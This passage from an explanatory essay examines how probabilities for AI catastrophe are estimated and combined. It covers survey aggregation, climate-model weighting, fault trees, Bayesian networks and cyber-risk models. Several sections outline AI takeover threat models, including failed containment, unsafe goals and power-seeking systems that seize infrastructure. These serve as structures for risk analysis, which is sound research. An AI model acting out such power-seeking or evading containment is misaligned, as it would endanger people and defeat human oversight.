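The forecaster in the earlier example, who was unsure whether alignment is hard or easy, had a more useful range. With Carlsmith's weights for the other stages, her probability of catastrophe was about 22% if alignment is hard and 0.2% if it is easy. Her overall credence was still a single number, 11%, but the range showed how far it would move if she learned which was true.

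### How 18.7% became 1.6%

The 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies ranges to Carlsmith's stages. Its author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that AGI had been invented and set no deadline for a catastrophe. They also added a stage to exclude cases where people deliberately tell the AI to do something catastrophic.

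The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%. When the survey asked directly for the probability that out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe, the average was 23.2%. The author then borrowed a method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018):

1. Pick one respondent's answer to the first question at random.
2. Do the same for each of the other questions, usually ending up with answers from several different people.
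3. Multiply the six answers.
4. Repeat the process 5,000 times.

About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or more. The author took the average of all the products to be 1.6% and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Many of the products are low because a high answer can't cancel out a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even if the sixth answer is 100%, the product stays at 1.3%. This explains why the products cluster near zero, but not why their average should be 1.6%.

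Sandberg, Drexler and Ord were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when some estimates imply that there should be many. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there are ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance that there are none, so seeing none should not surprise us. We therefore can't use the average number of civilisations to judge how likely it is that any exist. AI risk is different because we are averaging probabilities. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe is 18%, as one reader of the essay pointed out.

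### Ordinary and geometric means

Suppose a forecaster has two models of AI risk and a credence of 50% in each. The probability of catastrophe is 1% under one model and 40% under the other. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is (1% + 40%) / 2 = 20.5%. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is √(0.01 × 0.4), or about 6.3%.

Her credence in catastrophe should be 20.5%. In 1,000 such situations, she would expect 5 catastrophes from the 500 where the first model is right and 200 from the 500 where the second is right, or 205 in total. If she charged 6.3 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a catastrophe occurs, she would expect to lose about 14 cents per ticket.

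Geometric means don't give a consistent set of probabilities. The two models put the chance of survival at 99% and 60%, and the geometric mean of those is 77%. The geometric mean for catastrophe is 6.3%, so the two add up to about 83% instead of 100%.

The essay avoids this inconsistency by averaging odds instead of probabilities. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so the odds in the example are about 0.0101 and 0.667. Their geometric mean is 0.082, which corresponds to a probability of 7.6%, and the same method gives 92.4% for survival. These add up to 100%, but 7.6% is still far too low for someone who thinks that either model could be right.

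The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify for combining forecasts from several people who have considered the same evidence. If they all then learn something that doubles each person's odds, the combined odds double too, so it makes no difference whether they update before or after combining. One reader of the essay also pointed to two large comparisons in which this method did better than the ordinary mean or the median, but recommended the ordinary mean for models whose assumptions are mutually exclusive.

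So the three figures answer different questions:

- 20.5% is the credence of someone who is equally confident in two rival models.
- 7.6% is a reasonable way to combine the forecasts of two people who have each taken everything into account.
- 6.3% is the typical size of the two estimates on a scale where a tenfold difference counts the same everywhere. It isn't a probability of catastrophe.

The essay treats its 5,000 products as possible worlds, but averages them as if they were forecasts to be pooled. Anyone who accepts the products as possible worlds has to reject the 1.6%, because if 5% of these worlds have a risk of at least 50%, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

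Several readers raised similar objections. The author replied that there was a reasonable case for either average, that the preference for the geometric mean was weak, and that the main point was the spread of results. But the headline figure was the geometric mean, 1.6%, and the ordinary mean of the same products is about 9.6%.

### Combining answers from different people

The other main objection is that the method combines answers from different respondents. Suppose one person gives each of the six stages 10% and another gives each 99%. Their totals are 0.0001% and 94%, with an ordinary mean of 47%. If someone instead picks each stage's answer at random from the two of them, the ordinary mean of the products is only 2.6%, because mixing gives little weight to the possibility that one person is right about all six stages.

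The essay acknowledges that its method is very sensitive to correlations between the stages. In reply to readers, the author published the correlations between answers and judged them too weak to overturn the conclusion. The author also multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, which keeps their correlations intact:

| | Answers mixed between respondents | Each respondent's own answers |
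|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean of the products | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Not everyone answered every question, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable. But they suggest that mixing the answers lowers the ordinary mean by almost half, which the author thought tolerable because the estimate was already uncertain by a factor of ten. The choice of average has a much larger effect, lowering the result by a factor of six or more in both columns.

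When the answers are mixed independently, the arithmetic mean of the products should equal the product of the arithmetic means for the six stages. A reader pointed this out, and the author calculated that product as 9.7%, almost exactly what the simulation had given. The 5,000 draws therefore show how widely the products vary but add nothing to the forecast.

The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few very low answers. Another reader suggested dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, which raised the result from 1.6% to about 7%. In the two-model example, lowering the first model's 1% to 0.01% barely changes the ordinary mean but cuts the geometric mean of the odds from 7.6% to 0.8%.

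### When the range is worth having

The author's best defence of ranges was a comparison with buying a house. Suppose a house has a 50% yearly risk of fire if a careless electrician wired it and a 1% risk if somebody else did. The owner should want to know who did the wiring, because she would replace it if it was the careless electrician and leave it alone otherwise. If she knew only the average risk, she couldn't tell that this was worth finding out.

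The two-model example shows how much it can be worth to learn which model is right. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a precaution that costs 10 would certainly prevent it. At a risk of 20.5%, the expected loss without the precaution is 20.5, so the forecaster should take the precaution. If she could first learn which model is right, she would pay 10 only when the risk is 40% and accept an expected loss of 1 when it is 1%. Her average cost would fall from 10 to 5.5, so the information is worth up to 4.5 units. It would be worth nothing if both models gave 20.5%, even though her credence would be the same.

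A range is useful in this way only if its ends correspond to facts that someone could discover. The essay's range comes from differences between people's answers, which may not match any such facts. One reader imagined two survey respondents who would both answer 50%. The first thinks survival depends on a fair coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. If everyone in the survey were like the second respondent, the answers would show no spread, even though research into the difficulty of alignment could be extremely valuable. A survey could detect this uncertainty by asking each person how likely survival is if alignment is easy and how likely it is if alignment is hard.

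## How do climate scientists weight models that are not independent?

Five forecasters who formed their views from the same paper are not five separate sources of evidence, and taking the mean or range of their answers doesn't correct for that. Climate scientists have a similar problem with computer models. Several dozen groups run models that simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Many of these groups run the same experiments for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, whose fifth and sixth generations are called CMIP5 and CMIP6. A set of models run on the same question is called an ensemble.

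Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, describe two hopes that researchers have for an ensemble: that a result is robust if the models agree on it and, more ambitiously, that an outcome which appears in 70% of the models has a probability of about 70%. Both would be reasonable if the ensemble were a random sample of good models. Instead, it consists of models from whichever institutions have the resources and interest to take part, so researchers call it an "ensemble of opportunity".

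### Counting relatives as strangers

Treating the models as a random sample requires strong assumptions. According to *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010), the models must be independent draws from an infinite population of possible models, and the average of that population must be the true future climate. Under these assumptions, if the projections of *n* models have a variance of s², the error in their average has a variance of s²/*n*.

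Suppose nine groups each submit one climate model, and the models' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 °C. The standard error of their average is 0.9/√9 = 0.3 °C. If each group instead submits four nearly identical versions of its model, there are 36 models and the standard error falls to about 0.15 °C, although the extra versions add no information about the climate. The 2010 paper assumes that the analyst has already adjusted for this kind of dependence. But adjusting for copies doesn't help if every model omits the same process, because the average then converges on the wrong answer.

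Near-copies are common among climate models. *ClimateSet* (2023), which describes a collection of climate simulations for machine learning, notes that ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric component as the HadGEM3 models. The number of runs per model also varies, from one to 97. Eos, a science magazine, reports on a family tree of 167 models based on the code for their atmospheric physics. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma, 2023) sorts them into 12 main families. *Supplement for 'Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks'* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) reports that one family had 3 entries in CMIP3, 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6.

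Some of this sharing is justified, because every model should represent a process in much the same way where observations settle how it works. Abramowitz and colleagues say that independence matters only where the observations leave room for error. This makes independence hard to define. Two models can represent clouds independently but the ocean in practically the same way, so whether they count as one model or two depends on the question being studied.

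Climate scientists have usually given every model equal weight, a practice they call model democracy. In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) write that this assumes the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and distributed around reality, and that their range matches our actual uncertainty. They add that, strictly speaking, none of these conditions holds. Some models they examined had almost no Arctic sea ice in the present day, so it makes little sense to give those models equal weight in projecting when the ice will disappear.

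Climate scientists still use equal weights because the alternatives have problems too. They have not agreed on how to use a model's errors about the past to estimate how well it will predict the future. Putting most of the weight on a few models is risky because those models may be wrong, and some people think it is inappropriate for an international assessment to exclude a country's model.

### How one scheme discounts near-copies

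Knutti and colleagues give less weight to a model if it is far from observations or close to other models. The weight of model *i*, before rescaling so that all the weights add up to 1, is

wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²)),

where the sum runs over every other model *j*.

- Dᵢ is the distance between model *i* and observations, such as the typical size of its errors about past temperatures.
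- Sᵢⱼ is the distance between model *i* and model *j*, measured in a similar way.
- σ_D sets how quickly a model loses weight as its distance from observations grows.
- σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as similar.

The numerator depends only on accuracy. It is exp(−1), or about 0.37, for a model at a distance of σ_D, and exp(−4), or about 0.018, for a model twice as far away, which is about a twentieth as much.

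The denominator roughly counts how many times the model appears in the ensemble. If no other model is close, every term in the sum is almost zero and the denominator is about 1. If one other model is identical, the distance between them is 0, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator and makes it 2, so each of the two gets half a share. If one other model is at a distance of σ_S, the denominator is 1.37 and the model gets 1/1.37, or 73%, of a share.

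Adding a copy of a model therefore doesn't shift the average, whereas the near copy in the earthquake logic tree did. Suppose models A and B fit the observations equally well, are far apart, and project 3 °C and 5 °C of warming. If we add an exact copy of A, equal weighting lowers the average from 4 °C to 3.7 °C. The formula gives A and its copy 25% each and B 50%, so the average stays at 4 °C.

Knutti and colleagues acknowledge that if two groups work separately and both get close to the truth, their models will also be close to each other, and the formula will treat them as copies. They think this problem matters little for Arctic sea ice, where the models are much further from the observations than duplicates are from each other.

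The analyst also has to choose which observations to use and how strictly to judge models against them. A very large σ_D brings back model democracy, and a very small one puts almost all the weight on a few models. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Wendy Parker, Knutti and colleagues ask which models are adequate for predicting a particular quantity instead of which is best overall. A model can therefore have one weight for sea ice and another for rainfall. However, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *How climate projections change with different model subsets* reports that choosing an ensemble to do well on one variable makes its estimates of other variables worse and its uncertainty ranges too narrow.

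### What the weights do to projected warming

In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (2020), Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues applied an updated version of the scheme to 33 CMIP6 models. They judged the models' accuracy by temperature and air pressure between 1980 and 2014, giving half of the weight to the temperature trend. The table gives projected warming from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100.

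| | Mean with equal weights | Mean with the new weights | Likely (66%) range with the new weights | Change in width of the likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High emissions | 4.1 °C | 3.7 °C | 3.1 to 4.6 °C | −13% |
| Low emissions | 1.1 °C | 1.0 °C | 0.7 to 1.4 °C | −24% |

The best-performing model received about 13% of the total weight, four times what it would have received under equal weighting, and the three worst received about 0.1% each. The mean projected warming fell because several of the models that project the most warming simulated the past climate poorly.

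To check how the formula handles copies, Brunner and colleagues took one run from a model and entered it as if it were a new model. When they did this with MIROC6, which has no close relatives, the original's weight fell by almost half and no other model's weight changed. With MPI-ESM1-2-HR, the original's weight fell by only about 20%, and the weights of several other models, most of which share components with it, also fell.

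They also tested whether the weights improve forecasts. Since they couldn't observe the climate of 2100, they treated an older CMIP5 model as the real world, weighted the CMIP6 models by how well they matched its simulated past, and compared the weighted forecast with its simulated future. They repeated this with 27 older models. The median improvement in forecast skill was between 12% and 22%, depending on the period and emissions, but the weights made the forecast worse in about 15% of cases.

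Brunner and colleagues used a similar exercise to set the strictness of the weighting. They chose the smallest σ_D at which 80% of the pretend worlds fell inside the forecast's central 80% range. The weighted ranges have a better claim to be probabilities than the quality grades in some earthquake logic trees, because this exercise compared the stated percentages with how often they were right. But like Grandori and colleagues' test of earthquake models, it cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share.

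Models' accuracy seems to matter more than copying between them when projecting global temperature. *Future Global Climate*, a chapter in the sixth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), describes an experiment that treated any two CMIP5 models with the same atmosphere or ocean component as one model. This changed the average and range of projected global warming by much less than 0.1 °C, but it substantially affected how far the models seemed to agree about El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Copies shift an average only if they lie mostly on one side of it. Kuma found that weighting models by code family partly removed the difference in climate sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6, apparently because the copies did lie mostly on one side.

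### Models that warm too fast

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports that 18% of CMIP6 models have a sensitivity above 5 °C. But evidence from past climates, recent warming and physics had narrowed the plausible range, and the IPCC considered 2.5 to 4 °C likely. Weighting all models equally would have let a group of doubtful models raise the projections.

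To project future warming, the IPCC averaged the results of three studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections to fit observed warming. It then ran a much simpler climate model, called an emulator, using the IPCC's own assessed values for climate sensitivity, and gave the emulator's results and the studies' average equal weight. For high emissions, this produced a central estimate of 3.5 °C above 1995–2014. According to Carbon Brief, the IPCC's projections for 2100 are between 0.2 and 0.7 °C below the plain average of the models, depending on emissions. The IPCC called the warming rates in the hottest models very unlikely but did not exclude them.

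The IPCC averaged these sources percentile by percentile, which is not how rival models combine under the probability axioms. Suppose one method gives a 90% probability to warming between 2 and 3 °C, with 5% on either side, and another does the same for 4 to 5 °C. Averaging the percentiles gives a 90% range of 3 to 4 °C. But someone with a credence of 50% in each method should give that range no more than 5%, since each method gives it at most 5%. The IPCC's methods gave similar results for global temperature, so the way it combined them probably mattered little.

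For most other quantities, the IPCC used the models' range but reinterpreted it. In IPCC language, "likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, and "very likely" means 90% to 100%. With 40 models, about 36 will lie between the ensemble's 5th and 95th percentiles, so counting models would make this range "very likely". The IPCC called it only "likely" because its experts judged that the models did not cover all the uncertainty. According to its chapter, there is no universal, robust method for weighting the models, so expert judgement has to be part of the assessment.

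Readers have often missed this. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) looked at five regional reports that used the sea-level ranges from the previous IPCC assessment without help from an IPCC author. The IPCC authors had meant the ranges to have a probability of about 66%. Four reports took the probability to be 90% and one took it to be at least 66%, so none gave the intended meaning.

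The IPCC rates confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. An estimate can therefore be "likely" with low confidence.

### Sea level without a single distribution

The greatest disagreement about sea level is over how fast the ice sheets of Antarctica and Greenland could break up. The first three IPCC assessments left rapid ice loss out of their projections as improbable. Researchers were then surprised by observations that existing ice-sheet models could not explain, and the fourth assessment omitted a likely range.

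For the sixth assessment report, the authors had four sets of ice-sheet projections. Two came from projects that compare many ice-sheet models, a third from a single model in which tall ice cliffs collapse into the sea, and the fourth from a structured survey of experts. They did not agree on weights for the four. They calculated a separate probability distribution of sea-level rise from each and reported the range of distributions, called a probability box or p-box.

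Suppose one method gives a 17th percentile of 0.6 metres and an 83rd of 1.0 metre, and another gives 0.7 and 1.7 metres. The box's range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd, or 0.6 to 1.7 metres. Both methods give this range a probability of at least 66%. The first method gives a 17% chance of more than 1 metre. If the second gives 60%, the box gives the chance only as a range, from 17% to 60%.

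The IPCC published a narrower box based on the first two projections, with medium confidence, and a wider one based on all four, with low confidence. It took its "likely" range only from the narrower box. In its high-impact storyline, the least understood processes could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 if emissions are high. Kopp and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity", meaning that several distributions are reasonable and analysts either cannot agree on how to weight them or have no confidence in any weighting.

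A box makes decisions harder because a planner cannot calculate an expected cost from it. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) describes an alternative, minimax regret, that needs no weights on climate models. It recommends the choice whose greatest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. Suppose a low sea wall costs 10 in total if the sea rises slowly and 60, including flood damage, if it rises fast, while a high wall costs 30 either way. The low wall's greatest regret is 60 − 30 = 30 and the high wall's is 30 − 10 = 20, so the rule recommends the high wall. But somebody still has to decide which models are credible enough to include, and including one far-fetched model can change the recommendation.

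### Scenarios without probabilities

Future warming also depends on how much people emit. Climate scientists usually give a separate projection for each emissions scenario, such as the high and low ones above, without saying how probable the scenario is.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to this in 2001, arguing that if experts refuse to supply probabilities, users will make up their own with less knowledge. His point is clearest for people who cannot influence the world's emissions, such as a town's planners. If the town has a 20% chance of serious flooding under low emissions and 60% under high emissions, the planners need to know how much weight to put on each scenario. Equal weights give a 40% chance of flooding, while a 10% weight on high emissions gives 24%.

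Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices and so do not have probabilities in the way that physical quantities do. A government deciding whether to cut emissions wants to know what follows from each choice, and a forecast of its own decision doesn't help. This is a good reason to publish the conditional results, but not to leave out the weights, which a town planner using the same projections needs.

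In practice, experts make rough judgements about scenarios. Kopp and colleagues say that current policies lead to emissions well below the high scenario and significantly above the low one. They see it as a notable limitation that the wider sea-level boxes exist only for those two scenarios.

Climate scientists rarely use logic trees for projections of the global climate and usually rely on ensembles instead. Analysts of tsunamis and storm surges, however, have borrowed logic trees from seismology. A sea-level projection could easily be drawn as a logic tree, with forks for the emission scenario, the climate model and the ice-sheet method. But the IPCC's sea-level work assigns no weights to the emission scenarios or the ice-sheet methods, so nobody could multiply the weights along each path and add up the results, as an earthquake analyst does.

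### Are the results probabilities?

When a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain, it often means that rain falls in 70% of its simulations. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) points out that this is a statement about a model, with no completely clear link to reality. Weather services can test the link by counting how often it rains after such forecasts. In *Predicting weather and climate* (2010), Parker concluded that these tests can give people good reasons to trust probabilities from weather ensembles, but that no comparable argument is available for the climate of the distant future.

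In 2007 the physicist David Stainforth and colleagues went further, arguing that observations can't calibrate a model for conditions that have never occurred, so using observations to weight models and produce probabilities misleads the public. The philosopher Gregor Betz prefers to read model results as possibilities. On his view, a credible simulation of 5 °C of warming shows that 5 °C can't be ruled out, but ten such simulations don't make it ten times as probable.

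These arguments are strong against treating the share of models that give a result as its probability, but weaker against the IPCC's "likely", which reports the judgement of experts who have looked at the models along with other evidence. That judgement can be a credence, though a vague one, and others can ask whether it is well founded.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) still describes combining an ensemble into one projection as an unresolved problem, and argues that policymakers should accept that any of the credible models may be correct. It also questions a common defence of averaging, that the average of the models matches past climate better than the models typically do. This better match may simply follow from algebra. If the truth is 5 and two models give 2 and 4, their squared errors are 9 and 1, with a mean of 5. The average of the models is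 3, with a squared error of 4. The squared error of the average can never exceed the mean squared error of the models, even when, as here, every model is too low.

### Forecasts that share an argument

Suppose six people estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Four rely on the same argument and say 5%. The other two each have a separate argument, and both say 30%. The plain average is 13%. If each argument gets equal weight, the average is (5% + 30% + 30%)/3, or about 22%. An organiser who calculates both can see how much the answer depends on treating the four as independent. The gap may be small, as it was for shared components and global temperature.

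One share for all four is probably too little. People who use the same premises may still have thought separately about how probable each one is, just as two climate models can use the same atmosphere component but different ocean components. An organiser could give the four between one and four shares in total, but would have to choose the amount by judgement.

The formula of Knutti and colleagues measures how similar results are, so it would miss an argument shared by people whose results differ. Carlsmith's reviewers all read the same report, yet their totals differed enormously. Judged by distance alone, the most extreme reviewer would look almost perfectly independent, although all the totals could easily omit a route to catastrophe that the six premises leave out. Two people who both say 5% for unrelated reasons would look like copies. The code genealogy is a better guide for AI risk.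 To apply the same approach, the organiser has to ask people which arguments and sources their numbers came from.

The other half of the formula can hardly be applied to forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because nobody can compare them with 35 years of observations. Agreement among forecasters can't replace that comparison, because four people who have accepted the same mistaken premise will agree, and their average will look more reliable with each new person they persuade.

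## Can an AI risk model be built so that its weights behave as probabilities?

Even without a record of past AI catastrophes, forecasters can build a model that shows how its parts depend on one another and what it leaves out. Risk analysts have been trying to build such models for about ten years.

### A fault tree without numbers

Engineers connect the events in a fault tree with logic gates. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen for the event above it to happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree of this kind. Near the top, an AND gate joins six conditions:

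- A superintelligence can arise from an AI that repeatedly improves itself.
- Somebody builds the AI that starts this process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Lower branches list ways some of these conditions could arise, often with an "other" branch for whatever the list misses. Barrett and Baum treated each item in the tree as true or false and assigned no probabilities, because they thought rigorous estimates would take much more research. Anyone who assigns probabilities must also make each one conditional on the others, as in Carlsmith's argument, and the tree has no place to record those conditions.

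Barrett and Baum were unsure even about some of the gates. Developers might give an AI safe goals, make its goals stable, keep it open to correction while it improves, or find some other measure. One of these four might be enough, or all four might be necessary. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate joining them "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is about 6% when one working measure is enough and about 94% when all four have to work. Choosing the right gate therefore matters more than any reasonable correction to the 50%.

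### How a Bayesian network stores dependence

In a Bayesian network, arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. Each node has a table of probabilities, with a separate entry for every combination of the nodes that point to it. Here is an invented example with three yes-or-no nodes:

- A company is racing a rival: 50%.
- Its tests miss a dangerous flaw: 40% if it is racing, 10% if not.
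- Its system causes a serious accident: if the company is racing, 50% when the tests missed a flaw and 10% when they did not. If it isn't racing, 30% and 2%.

Racing makes an accident more likely in two ways, because a company in a hurry tests less and also watches its system less closely after release. The seven numbers give a 15.4% chance of an accident. We can also use them to update the chance that the company was racing, which rises from 50% to 84% if an accident happens.

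The tables grow quickly as arrows are added. A yes-or-no node with two arrows pointing to it needs four numbers, and one with ten arrows needs 1,024. A network of ten such nodes needs 1,023 numbers if every pair is connected, but no more than 35 if each node has at most two incoming arrows. Leaving out arrows reduces the count, but each missing arrow is a claim that knowing one node would not change the probability of another once we know the nodes that point to the second.

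As with Carlsmith's six weights, any numbers from 0 to 1 in these tables are coherent, provided that the arrows never form a loop. They remain coherent even if an analyst enters the overall accident rate where the rate for a racing company should be. The ban on loops also makes feedback awkward to represent. Accidents lead to regulation, and regulation affects later accidents, so the analyst needs separate nodes for each year.

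### Where current proposals get their numbers

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start from a specific scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small businesses with ransomware. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To estimate the effect of AI, they show experts a task from a standard test and ask what each of these numbers would be if that task were the hardest an AI model could solve. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They then discuss and revise their answers.

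For the scenario without AI, the numbers come mainly from past attacks, and an expert reviews them. To test this review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers invited 43 experts, and nine took part. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so the human experts made estimates for only one. For the others, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

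In seven of the nine scenarios, expected yearly damage was higher with the AI models of 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, which Murray and colleagues think is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, cutting off the high values that had raised the average. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a smaller effect for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could solve the easier ones too. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

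AI companies' safety policies often use vague terms such as "meaningful" or "significant" help for attackers. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose replacing this wording with a Bayesian network that calculates the probability that an AI model raises the risk beyond what society should tolerate. To combine opinion with data, the analyst can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from imaginary cases. If an expert says 30% and is confident enough for her estimate to count as ten cases, three of those are successes. If researchers then observe 12 successes in 20 real cases, the combined estimate is 15 out of 30, or 50%.

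Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, where an AI's skill with language and the quality of email filters both affect whether an employee opens an attacker's deceptive email. The network is only an illustration, and they do not propose a definitive threshold. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn an AI model's test results into probabilities, and no way to determine from data how much risk is intolerable.

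Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that without historical data, assessors should choose broad probability bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, instead of exact probabilities. Their workbook takes assessors through possible harms, with spaces to enter their own estimates and document their evidence and assumptions. It then combines the results in a report card.

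Bands reflect assessors' uncertainty better than single numbers do, but multiplying them can produce a very wide band. If three factors each lie between 10% and 100%, their product can lie anywhere between 0.1% and 100%. To report a narrower band for the product, an assessor has to judge which values within the bands are more likely, or which values tend to occur together.

### Where dependence can still go missing

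Murray and colleagues describe the framework from Wisakanto's group as multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance of harm if someone misuses it. This is the chain rule of probability, provided that each chance is conditional on all the earlier events.

In the cyberattack models, experts estimate each step given only the previous step and the AI's test score. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the attack fails if any step fails. This works if experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that every step so far has succeeded. It can go wrong if they take the phrase literally and consider only the previous step.

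Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 30% of the time. The chance of success at the first step is 60%. An attacker who succeeds at the first step has a 75% chance at the second, because that attacker is more likely to be skilled. An attacker who succeeds at nine steps is almost certainly skilled and has about a 90% chance at the tenth. The chance of completing all ten steps is 17%, but using 75% for every step after the first gives 4.5%. Each scenario in the study specifies the type of attacker, which should make this error smaller, but attackers of the same type still differ in skill.

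The models also treat the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, though Murray and colleagues expect an easier attack to attract more people. Suppose AI either barely helps, with 100 attackers succeeding 1% of the time, or helps a lot, with 300 succeeding 5% of the time. If both cases are equally likely, the expected number of successes is (1 + 15) / 2 = 8. Multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average success rate (3%) gives 6.

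The method does avoid one mistake in the *'Dissolving' AI Risk* essay. Each run of the simulation takes all its numbers from a single expert, so it never combines one expert's estimates for early steps with another's for later ones. However, the method sets the probability of success by unlisted routes to zero. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for these routes, but Murray and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

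### What 22 experts could not settle

People behind all three proposals helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It sorts unsolved problems into five groups: a model's structure, its scope and level of detail, the evidence behind it, how to validate it, and who should be responsible for it.

There is no agreement about which kind of diagram suits which risk. Most current models assume that their quantities are independent, which the paper calls "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The number of pairs that might be related grows from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten. Estimating all these relationships can add more uncertainty than it removes, which is a good argument for small models. Models also tend to describe a single moment,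 although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

Participants suspected that many models give only lower bounds because they cover just a few of the many possible scenarios. Adding detail might not help, since it can make a model look more accurate than its data allow.

A test can show that an AI is capable of something, but not how often people will use that capability or how much harm will follow. Few people know both AI and, for example, biological weapons well enough to estimate either. AI systems can simulate experts more cheaply, but that means relying on AI to estimate its own danger.

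Workshop participants favoured building several models and comparing them. Jackson and colleagues write that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence. As with climate models, this depends on how different the models really are, and models whose numbers come from the same few experts may not be very different. Comparing models can still be useful when their totals differ, because two models might rank the possible precautions in the same order.

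Participants thought that an organisation should not audit a model it helped build, and that new evidence should prompt an update even if none is scheduled. They discussed a body like the IPCC to bring the models together, but worried that companies and governments would press it to play down the risk.

### Rebuilding part of Carlsmith's argument

Some of these repairs can be tried on Carlsmith's stages 3 to 5. Suppose a forecaster takes stages 1 and 2 as given. She starts by rewriting the other three so that a well-informed judge could say whether each came true:

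- *Stage 3*: by the end of 2040, a major developer releases an AI system even though a named panel of outside evaluators has found that it seeks power in unintended ways.
- *Stage 4*: by the end of 2050, AI systems seeking power in unintended ways cause over $1 trillion of damage within a year, by the panel's estimate.
- *Stage 5*: by the end of 2070, such systems have controlled most of the world's electricity, weapons and communications for five years, despite governments' efforts to stop them.

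The five years replace Carlsmith's "permanently", which no judge could confirm. She can't reuse his 40% for stage 3, because his stage compared the difficulty of two engineering tasks and hers is an event. All her numbers are invented for this example.

Next she splits possible futures into two cases by the speed of AI progress, a common cause of the stages. She calls progress fast if less than two years pass between the first system the panel judges able to do $1 billion of damage on its own and the first it judges able to do $1 trillion. She then gives every stage a weight in each case, and adds a row for futures where stage 5 comes true but stage 3 or stage 4 does not.

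| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 30% | 70% |
| Stage 3 | 60% | 40% |
| Stage 4, given stage 3 | 70% | 50% |
| Stage 5, given stages 3 and 4 | 60% | 10% |
| Product of the three stages | 25.2% | 2% |
| Stage 5 by any other route | 3% | 1% |
| Total | 28.2% | 3% |

Her overall probability of losing control is (0.3 × 28.2%) + (0.7 × 3%), or 10.6%.

So far she has only ever moved forward in time. The probability axioms also require that

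P(3) × P(4 | 3) = P(4) × P(3 | 4),

because both sides equal the probability that stages 3 and 4 are both true. A week later, a colleague hides her earlier answers and asks about fast progress in reverse order. She gives the trillion-dollar damage a 45% chance. If the damage happens, she thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer had released a system the panel had warned about. These multiply to 27%, but her original answers gave 60% × 70% = 42%.

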